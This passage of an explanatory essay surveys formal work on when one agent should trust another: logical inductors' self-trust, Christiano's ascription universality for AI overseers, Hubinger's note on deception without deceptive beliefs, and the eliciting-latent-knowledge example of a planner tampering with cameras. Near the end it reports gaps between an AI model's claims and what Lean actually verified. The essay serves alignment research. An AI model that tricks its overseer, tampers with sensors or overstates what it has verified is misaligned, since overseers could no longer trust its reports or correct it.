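For a coherent agent that considers only finitely many outputs of B possible, the gradual threshold makes no difference. It is an average of sharp thresholds between p and p + δ, so an agent that satisfies the sharp inequality at each of them also satisfies the gradual one. Conversely, finitely many outputs leave a gap just below t. If the slope lies within this gap, w equals s for every possible output, and the slope can be arbitrarily close to t. The two conditions can therefore differ only if B's possible outputs can get arbitrarily close to the threshold.

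The general result extends the inequality from sentences to other quantities, as Total Trust requires. It also gives a limited form of delegation. Suppose the later self chooses whichever of two options it expects to be better, but shifts gradually from one to the other when its estimates are within δ of each other. The present self then expects this policy to be no worse than either fixed option, apart from a loss of at most δ and an error that shrinks to zero.

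### Sentences about the later credence

Self-reference shows why the threshold has to be gradual. Let Xₙ be the sentence "Pₘ(Xₙ) < 0.9", which is like the sentence G but refers to a later credence. If the price on day m is above 0.9, the sentence is false and traders can profit by selling. If the price is below 0.9, the sentence is true and they can profit by buying. The later credence therefore ends up within any margin of 0.9 that an efficient trader can specify.

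The inductor learns to expect this, so its present credence in Xₙ is also about 0.9. It is then about 10% confident that the later credence will be at least 0.9.

A sharp threshold at 0.9 would therefore fail here as it did for G. The left side of the inequality would be zero and the right side would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the gap would stay about the same no matter how long the inductor ran.

With a gradual threshold, a later credence that barely exceeds 0.9 gets almost no weight. If δ is 0.001 and the later credence is 0.9000001, w is 0.0001. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.000009. Both sides approach zero as n grows, and the theorem holds.

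The inductor can still expect to do better than its later self on such sentences if it learns whether the later credence will be above or below 0.9. If it learns only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.9, its own credence in Xₙ stays at about 0.9.

### When the other program is not a later self

Suppose B is a separate program that takes only polynomial time to make a claim about the nth box. Traders can run B and bet on what it outputs. If B is right about 90% of the boxes, and no efficient method can pick out an endless series of boxes on which its success rate is different, the inductor's credence in B's latest claim approaches 0.9. Even if B always reports certainty, the inductor treats its claims as evidence and corrects for its overconfidence.

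This guarantee requires B's success rate to be stable. *Logical Induction* gives an example of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a digit of pi, too far out to compute, is even. A credence of 0.5 in the sentences of each new block is sensible, yet at the end of any block, about 90% or more of all the sentences so far have the same truth value as that block.

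If B's mistakes came in such blocks, its overall record would keep swinging between good and bad. The inductor's average error still approaches zero on questions spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out the earlier answers before each new question comes up.

If B's estimate isn't ready by day n, no trader can use it on that day. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only the inductor's own credences. Its proof also fails for B, because it relies on selling shares at the later price. The inductor has to trade at its own price on day m, but nobody has to trade at B's estimate. If B's estimate is 0.9 and the inductor's price on day m is 0.2, a trader that owes 70 cents can raise only 20 cents by selling its share.

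The general result gives the inductor an indirect way to trust a slower program. Suppose B finishes by day m, and let w depend on B's estimate instead of the inductor's price. Then the present expectations of Xₙ × w and Pₘ(Xₙ) × w are about equal. Suppose also that, from some point on, the inductor's later credence exceeds the threshold whenever B's estimate does. The inductor will learn to expect this, so it will come to trust B before B has finished.

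But the inductor then trusts B only because it will follow B later, and the result gives it no reason to follow B. If the answers never arrive, traders can't profit from B being right.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorems describe what happens in the long run and give no date by which an inductor will trust its later self. An agent could assign arbitrary credences for the first billion days, follow the algorithm from then on, and still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in finitely many days.

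The theorem also guarantees little about later credences that the inductor considers unlikely. Suppose it expects w to be only 0.001 on a day when the shortfall may still be as large as 0.001. Then the left side of the inequality can be zero, so the inductor could be certain that if its later credence in Xₙ is high, Xₙ is false.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches for prices by brute force and checks each candidate against every relevant labelling of the sentences as true or false. Each additional sentence can double the number of labellings. The inductor doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it can't concentrate its computation on the ones that matter for a decision. *Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

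Any agent that meets the criterion must eventually trust its later credences, whether or not it has a good track record. This follows because the trader in the proof could collect its profit only from an inductor that set the prices on both days. In this respect an inductor resembles Lewis's immodest methods, which rate themselves at least as highly as any rival. But the criterion also constrains how the inductor's credences relate to the truth. A crystal-gazer who kept giving low credences to theorems that an efficient program could list would lose unlimited amounts of money to traders, however much she trusted her future visions.

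The guarantee applies only to the credences that the original algorithm would compute. If something alters the program before day m, as the drug LSQ would alter a person's judgement, the theorem gives the inductor no reason to trust the altered program's outputs.

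## Knowing everything another computation knows

A logical inductor can learn to rely on another program from its record. Overseeing a program is harder, because the program may have information that its record doesn't show. Suppose an overseer, B, rewards a program, C, for writing good original stories. C has processed a huge library and copies a plot from an obscure novel. B may be the better judge of fiction, but if it doesn't recognise the plot, it will reward the copy. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues more generally that overseeing a program through rewards can be difficult even when the overseer is smarter. The rewards work as intended if C can't predict any errors in B's ratings, but B being smarter than C doesn't guarantee this.

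Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what such an overseer would need, a property Christiano calls ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property when it is better informed than any given simpler computation. Christiano wanted to know whether two proposed methods of oversight could have it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for AI assistants. An idealised version, called HCH, is a huge team of people in which everyone can pass parts of a question to others. Both methods seem to depend on whether large teams of people can carry out every kind of reasoning that works, or whether some kinds are beyond human understanding.

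Christiano calls the question-answering system A. Here it is B, to match the notation used so far, and A is the agent judging whether B is better informed than C.

### What a computation believes

B's beliefs are its answers to questions in some fixed language, such as English. If B answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then it believes there probably are. This method would miss the beliefs of a liar or someone who speaks only Spanish, but an overseer is useful only for what it can report.

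C may be any computation, and Christiano considers several ways of ascribing beliefs to it.

- If C answers questions in some code, an observer can take its answers as its beliefs, or work out what beliefs would explain them.
- If C plays chess, an observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play is good for Black.
- If C outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, an observer can conclude that C knows it is prime.

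The last method requires supposing something mathematically impossible, since 113327 is prime, and Christiano doubts that anyone can make it precise. An observer can also apply these methods to part of C, such as a routine that arranges data in memory.

These methods can disagree. A chess program that seems to be trying to win has beliefs about the rules, but the same program could be interpreted as trying to play like a human, in which case it has beliefs about what people would do. Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, and instead requires B to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

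An ascription of beliefs to a computation C is reasonable if the person making it doesn't do the hard work of finding the answers. Suppose C answers "yes" to everything. Someone could go through a list of mathematical claims and credit C with believing only the true ones, but that person, not C, would have done the mathematics. Christiano uses examples like those above to show what he means by "reasonable", and considers this the least formal part of his definition.

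In the comments, one reader asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, and whether an image converter has beliefs about which format is better. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming there is a fact of the matter about what a program believes. An observer may say that the adding program has fixed beliefs about what pleases God, because arbitrary beliefs don't make C harder to match. C is hard to match only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

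Another reader objected that outputs don't determine beliefs, just as they don't determine preferences, so the observer is prescribing C's beliefs. Considering every reasonable ascription of beliefs avoids having to find the right one. But it makes the definition depend heavily on the word "reasonable", and nobody in the discussion offered a test for which ascriptions are reasonable.

### When B dominates C

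It would be too much to ask that B be more accurate than C about everything. Even if B had all of C's credences and then learned one more true fact, that fact would almost certainly mislead it about some claims. Christiano therefore compares the two from A's point of view. B dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the beliefs of B and C,

E[X | Φ] = E[B(X) | Φ].

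As before, E is A's own expectation. If A learns that B's estimate is about 0.9 and C's is about 0.2, A's estimate should be about 0.9. Informally, A would adopt B's estimate whatever C's was.

In the box example, B outputs 0.9 or 0.1 for the top chute, and A thinks B is calibrated. Let C be a much simpler program that can't trace the ball and knows only which way the box leans. The lean indicates the correct side 80% of the time, so C outputs 0.8 or 0.2. B's model ignores the lean, and B's errors are independent of C's.

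| B outputs | C outputs | How often | A's credence in X after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 37% | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 13% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 37% | 0.03 |

A expects a squared error of 0.09 from B and 0.16 from C, so it considers B more accurate. It would also adopt B's number if it received only B's output. But B doesn't dominate C, because receiving 0.2 from C after 0.9 from B lowers A's credence to 0.69. If someone adds the lean to B's model, B outputs the numbers in the last column. Its expected error then falls to about 0.075, and C's output no longer affects A's estimate. The new B still does worse than the old one on boxes where the lean is misleading.

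Whether B dominates C depends on how the two programs work as well as on their outputs. Suppose B calculates an answer and C has the same answer written into its code as a guess. A doesn't know either output in advance, so it may trust B but not C.

Dominance would solve the overseer's problem, at least on paper. Suppose B rewards C for each action a with B's estimate of its value, U(a), and C chooses action 1 over action 2 because the reward is higher. Let Φ be the information that B's estimate is higher for action 1, together with anything A has learned about C's beliefs. Then

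E[U(1) − U(2) | Φ] = E[B(U(1)) − B(U(2)) | Φ] > 0.

A therefore expects C to have chosen the better action. In the case of the copied story, any reasonable ascription would include C's knowledge of the novel, so B would have to know about the copying too. But this argument applies only while C chooses the action with the higher reward, and C may stop doing so in situations unlike those in its training.

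No single B can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than B. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of systems, with a member B[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if B[C] always dominates C. B[C] may have more resources when C is more complex, and in practical versions it can also inspect C. For example, if C is a neural network in training, the debaters might have access to its internal workings. Ideally B[C] would need only slightly more power than C. Christiano hoped to show, for instance, that an idealised team with some fixed multiple of another team's budget dominates that team.

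### Problems with the equation

When Φ concerns only B, the equation is close to Reflection, so it also rules out programs that doubt themselves, including the repaired red and blue program.

Sentences about B also cause problems. Christiano requires Φ to be simple and to leave a margin, so A may learn that B's estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91 but not that it is exactly 0.9. He thought at least some condition of this kind was needed to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. But a margin isn't enough for a sentence like G, which states that B's credence in G is below 0.9. If A learns that this credence is above 0.9, the equation requires A to be more than 90% confident of G, although G must be false. Unlike the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, Christiano's equation doesn't allow for error.

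The equation also requires B to know everything A knows. If A has just thought of a random number, B can't dominate anything from A's perspective unless it knows that number. One reader suggested a weaker condition, under which C's beliefs must not change A's estimate of X once A has heard B's estimate.

Christiano replied with an abstract counterexample, which works as follows. A has secretly chosen the first of two crates, and X is the weight of that crate. B and C both know that the crates weigh 10 and 20 kilos, but not which one A chose. B's estimate of X is 15. If A then hears from C that the first crate weighs 10 kilos, A's estimate changes from 15 to 10. The weaker condition therefore fails, even though B knows everything C knows.

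A could avoid this by querying B for the weight of each crate before taking input from C. But if the only requirement were that C add nothing to B's combined answers, the original red and blue program would pass, because its answers reveal its colour even though they always favour the wrong colour.

### Judging from a third perspective

The definition compares B and C from A's perspective, and A may know less than either of them. Suppose A believes that the lean of the box has nothing to do with where the ball comes out. When the original B outputs 0.9 and C outputs 0.2, A keeps its credence at 0.9. A therefore thinks B dominates C on this question. But the ball comes out at the top in only 69% of such cases, and C has a useful clue that neither A nor B is using. A needs good credences to judge whose credences are good, which is the difficulty Lewis raised about inductive methods.

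Someone who knows more can also be harder to satisfy. Christiano says a debate he judges himself might be universal from his perspective, but a debate judged by Alice can't be universal to him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Engineers at Google might conclude their AI serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. Christiano thinks people should expect such disagreement about any product.

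He defends the subjective definition by pointing out that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. If B dominates C from their perspective, they no longer expect C to defeat B. Something bad may still happen, but the original argument for expecting it no longer applies. For B to dominate C, A must continue to trust B whatever permitted information it receives about the beliefs of B and C, which is a stronger condition than A not having noticed a problem. A can still be wrong about how those beliefs relate to the world, as in the example of the leaning box.

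The problem becomes more serious if the designers limit what the people in an HCH team can see, which they might do because strange or very complex inputs could make people behave badly. People can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once, so a restricted team may lack knowledge that the designers have. The team would then not be universal from the designers' perspective. The designers would have to judge it from an "impoverished" perspective that also lacks this knowledge, and then decide whether that perspective is good enough. Christiano admits that this risks begging the question, though he thinks it is probably all right.

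One reader objected that people have no reason to trust a perspective worse than their own. Christiano replied that someone who would expect good outcomes from an AI if they knew little chemistry should be fairly happy, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would see coming. This is weak reassurance for anyone who knows chemistry. Christiano agreed that a good definition wouldn't require such roundabout claims, but he thought a proof might have to use a less informed perspective because nobody can write down everything they know. He expected the definition to change before anyone relied on it in this way.

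He hoped that a better definition would use the idea of justified belief and not depend on a judge at all. But he saw no way to begin, and thought that philosophers, despite long work on similar problems, had not made enough progress for his purposes.

### What counts as a trick

Christiano claims that if B dominates C, A won't expect C to succeed in tricking B. In reply to a reader's question, Christiano said this means that C has no expected advantage over B in identifying an attack, which is a stronger claim than that C's chance of success is below 50%. Suppose B thinks there is a 2% chance that a computer design contains an exploitable flaw. If A then learns that C chose the design hoping to exploit such a flaw, A's estimate should still be 2%. If C had good evidence of a flaw, B would have known about it and given a higher estimate.

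The same applies if C tries to exploit a predictable weakness in B's reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain projects. B would know about the weakness, so if it kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense be endorsing the result. But C can still win by luck if it acts on an assumption that B considers silly and that turns out to be true.

Luck matters more if someone chooses C from many candidates. If each of a thousand programs has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past B, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. A search that picks out the successful program is also a computation, and it may have knowledge that B lacks. Christiano's solution requires B to dominate the whole process, including the search.

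### Programs that work for unknown reasons

Machine learning is a search of this kind. Suppose C searches for a simple program, f, that correctly labels a set of images, then runs f on a new image. Even if nobody understands how f works, its success gives A a reason to trust it. So B has to know everything that f's methods imply about the new image, including things that f's label doesn't reveal.

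Christiano considers how B might come to know everything f knows. If f makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", B can see that the rules explain the training data, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions. If f simulates a room atom by atom, B also has to translate facts about atoms into facts about the people in the room. It can search for a translation that fits what it already knows about the people. Christiano hopes this search would not be much harder than the one that found f.

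A more alien method is harder to match. Suppose f forecasts the stock market with a large table of numbers. Each row and column stands for some unnamed property of the world, and each entry is the chance that two properties occur together. Among the tables that meet certain constraints, f chooses the one with the largest determinant (a number calculated from all the entries) and reads its forecast from one corner. B can check the forecasts against past prices, but it can't check the other entries without knowing what the rows and columns stand for.

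B could conclude that the method happens to predict the market. Or it could find labels for the rows under which the constraints match known facts, and suppose that the real world tends to resemble tables with large determinants. The second hypothesis explains both the constraints and the successful forecasts, so B may find it more probable and begin to trust the other entries. Christiano calls this argument speculative, partly because he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that covers it.

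He was much more worried about opaque programs that simply work than about programs that design other programs. If f designs a program, g, and has good reasons to expect it to work, a B that dominates f will know those reasons. B can then try to dominate g from a slightly better-informed position.

### Deception without beliefs

Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* points out that a program can behave deceptively without having deceptive beliefs. If a program plans to deceive its programmers, a table listing its output for every input would behave the same way without doing any thinking. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the table only by examining its internal workings may therefore conclude that it is safe. Real AI systems won't be giant tables, but training could still build harmful responses into a system that does no planning of its own, and making the finished system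 transparent would then not be enough.

Christiano agreed that B should dominate the training process. He replied that the table is easy to dominate, but the process that produced it may not be.

Hubinger also defines universality differently, as a kind of honesty, where a system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. A reader's question, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019), gives the example of a streetlight that turns on in the dark. Its only belief is whether it is dark, and it states this openly, so it passes Hubinger's test, but it would be useless as an overseer. The reader suggested that Hubinger's condition describes a C that is easy to dominate, since an overseer that understands what C openly states knows everything C knows. Christiano thought Hubinger's version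 was probably the better approach in the long run, although it was harder to use in his own arguments about overseers. He added that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, was calling a similar property "belief closure".

Christiano later worked on getting a system to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that uses these predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking recordings. Some of these actions may involve tampering with the cameras, and the model may "know" this even though the recordings look fine. The task is to train a system to report such facts honestly, but this still requires some account of what the model knows beyond what it was trained to predict.

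## Trust between two learning programs

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: an agent A trusts a program B if A would not want to modify B when given the chance. A program would also be easier to rely on if it reported everything it knows.

Whether a listener would change the choices of Alice, the overconfident forecaster, depends on which changes are possible. Suppose she can buy a rain ticket for 0.72. A listener who could only make her always buy or always decline would leave her alone, because she does better than either fixed choice. But a listener who could change her response to a single forecast would make her decline when she is 75% sure of rain, since those purchases lose money on average.

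Suppose the only way to modify B is to fix its choice in advance, and A would reject this modification in every possible decision. Then A would rather let B choose than choose for itself. This condition is called Value, and it implies that A also has Total Trust in B. Trust is harder to achieve when A has finer control over B.

The definition also applies to tiling, in which a property persists because the agent that has it does not want to change it. Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones. A safety constraint seldom tiles alone. For example, if the argument that it will last relies on how the agent makes decisions, that way of making decisions has to last too.

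A and B can also be different agents. For a group of people, trusting an AI system means having no reason to wish it were different. For an AI system, trusting a person means having no incentive to interfere with the person's decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

One reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether researchers could assume that part of an AI's learning algorithm never changes, which might make the AI's safety easier to prove. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thinks that if a system would drop its constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively fighting it, even if they never give it that chance.

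### Why an agent might want to rewrite itself

An agent may want to change its later self even if it fully trusts that self's credences. In the counterfactual mugging problem, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and one that would refuse can expect $0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $10, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential, would refuse. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite its later self so that it pays.

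Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the action that the agent would have committed to before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues set out to prove that an agent using this theory would not choose to modify itself. They consider two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, meaning an action for every observation the agent might make, with memories counting as part of the observation. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about what it will do in other situations.

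Choosing one action at a time can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green both times. But if a UDT 1.0 agent is 90% confident that it presses red on the other occasion, it values red at $4.50 and green at $1, so it presses red. It would press green if it could also force its later self to do the same, because that guarantees $10.

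### Two theorems about updateless agents

In the model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. An agent can therefore behave exactly like a self-modifying one by using these counterparts and then choosing the responses that self-modification would have forced.

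Both theorems assume a fair world, where policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for using C++ instead of Python. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one an agent could lose utility simply for staying the same.

Fairness is enough to ensure that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification, and in a fair problem the two are equally good.

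Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, so no decision involves trusting another decision. Powerful agents also can't realistically work out all their responses in advance. The result therefore doesn't address the Vingean problem of trusting choices one cannot foresee.

UDT 1.0 does leave later choices open, but its theorem needs a further assumption, called coordination. This assumption says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent judges each action in that policy, taken alone, to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. This excludes the agent that presses red twice, because pressing green twice is better overall but that agent judges each green press to be worse. Given fairness and coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

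The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of anything about how it makes them.

### Reasoning about a choice one cannot predict

They then try to derive trust from what the agent knows about its own decision procedure. Their next theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces the coordination assumption with narrower ones and revises the fairness assumption:

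- **Limited modification.** A self-modifying action changes exactly one response to another observation, and cannot force another self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a response is worth the same as using the harmless double, on the supposition that the later self would have chosen that response anyway.
- **Self-knowledge.** The agent is certain that its later self will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility when considered alone.
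- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that this action also belongs to the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later.
- **Faith.** On the supposition that its later self will play its part in the best pair, whatever that part is, the agent expects at least as much as from the best pair it could name.

Suppose the agent considers forcing its later self to do b. By fairness, this is worth the same as some specific pair of actions, which can't be better than the best pair. By faith, the agent expects at least as much if its later self takes its action from the best pair. The later self will do that if it chooses the best action when considered alone, and the agent is certain that it will. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by forcing the choice.

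The agent never has to know what its later self will choose. An earlier version of the theorem didn't require this knowledge either, but it did require that learning one choice never change which other choice is best. That condition would exclude even a green-pressing agent in the button problem, since the best button for one press depends on the other press.

The weak point is the requirement of faith. Suppose an agent's full calculation would give its best chess move a 70% chance of winning. Before it has found that move, the agent must already expect at least a 70% chance of winning if it plays whichever move comes out best. Demski and colleagues admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent must know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is.

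The assumption also sets no upper limit on how highly an agent rates its later choices. An agent that wildly overrates them satisfies the assumption easily, and will leave its later self alone however badly that self decides. So an agent's unwillingness to modify its later self does not show that the later self is accurate. Lewis made a similar point about immodest methods.

The theorem also requires the agent to have exact expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's self-referring probabilities could meet this requirement approximately, but no program can compute them. The theorem also lets each modification change only one response, which is a severe limit. Demski and colleagues think they could relax it considerably, but not completely for an agent that learns from experience, because such an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

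### An agent that is still thinking

A more realistic theorem would apply to agents that are still working out their own estimates, such as logical inductors. But an agent using updateless decision theory acts on its prior, and an inductor's earliest credences can be almost arbitrary. An agent that followed the policy it would have committed to at the start could ignore everything it had worked out since.

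A variant of counterfactual mugging shows when an updateless agent should use later information. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should pay only if it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever the practice flips show, as it did with a fair coin.

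Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. But it is hard to decide what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thinking alone. They suggest using the agent's full list of credences. However, a logical inductor has credences in only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that lists them all is too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its credences to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem.

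A limited result exists for decisions based on logical induction. Under certain conditions, an inductor eventually trusts its own sequence of actions over any sequence an efficient program could prescribe, for a fixed number of steps.

### Actions that may disrupt the agent

The theorems so far treat self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. But a robot trying to modify itself may fail because its soldering iron slips, and a robot that only means to cross a hot room may damage its processor. In his 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, Demski instead has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He regards this as an incremental improvement.

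The idea for the paper came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested adding communication between different instances of an updateless agent. The button problem shows why this might help. If the agent can leave itself a note recording which button it pressed, its later self will press green after reading "green", since that pays $10 and red pays nothing. The agent can foresee this, so it presses green the first time and no longer has any reason to force the later choice.

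*Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), which Demski posted under the name abramdemski, describes how he wrote the paper. He started with an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong and discarded several drafts of a formal version. He also used the work to test how much Claude 4, an AI model from Anthropic, could help with the details of the theorem.

### One inductor for people and one for AI

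*Seeking Collaborators* warned that researchers could fully solve the problem of limited computation and still learn little about when people should trust AI, because the solution might apply mainly to AI systems whose values are already fixed. Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. According to MATS, he now wants a model that is somewhat closer to what happens at leading AI companies and in which agents act on their current credences.

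The model has two logical inductors, A, which represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and B, which represents the progress of AI. Demski has been working with Anson Berns on when A should trust B. They translate Total Trust, and the results that connect it with accuracy and delegation, into logical induction. This gives them a criterion of trustworthiness, which they use to assess specific proposals for building B. Demski has focused on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

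The self-trust theorem suggests what such a criterion would look like. The inequality would be the same, but the gradual weight w would depend on B's estimate of Xₙ instead of A's own later credence:

Eₙ[Xₙ × w] ≳ p × Eₙ[w].

A may fail to satisfy this condition, even though A and B are both logical inductors. If X is never proved or disproved, the logical induction criterion doesn't require A and B to agree about it, so A's credence might settle near 0.3 and B's near 0.8. But once A has worked out B's estimate, trust requires A's credence to be about 0.8 as well.

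This matters for one of the project's motivations, which is how people should give an AI system feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers. Nobody expects a proof to settle most of these questions, so B can't earn A's trust by answering them correctly before a proof is found.

One possible solution is for B to forecast what A will believe after much more inquiry. Suppose A thinks its credence in a moral claim will eventually be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and also thinks B can tell which. Because A trusts its own later credences, it should adopt the credence B forecasts. B can also build a track record, since A can eventually check B's forecasts against what it came to believe.

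### Proofs that their authors have not read

The project's results are provisional. In mid-2026 Demski and Berns were producing them mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and asking it to verify everything in Lean, a proof assistant. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the formal theorem statements. He was relying on conversations with the AI about what Lean had verified, and reading the ordinary mathematical versions as he would read a paper. These conversations and readings had already exposed several large gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected more. He has released the AI conversations, summaries and recorded meetings, and plans to write up the results himself once he understands them.

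Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions are reasonable or that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Lean would accept the coordination assumption in the earlier theorem for UDT 1.0, even though it nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion.

Demski lists several gaps between the model and reality that would remain even if all the results hold up. One is that the model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, which are a problem when B forecasts A's later beliefs. If A reads the forecast and adopts it, B will be right whether the forecast was 0.9 or 0.1, so B could have a perfect record without any information about the moral claim.

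The agents' decision theory is also naive, because it ignores updatelessness and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box contains $1,000. An agent that takes both boxes almost always gets just the $1,000, so before the prediction it would want to change itself to take only the closed box. Such an agent doesn't trust its own later decisions, under the definition of trust in Demski's earlier work.

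Finally, the project addresses only outer alignment, the question of whether the goal set for an AI system is the right one. Training may produce a system that pursues a different goal, and a proof that A should trust the intended B would not apply to that system.
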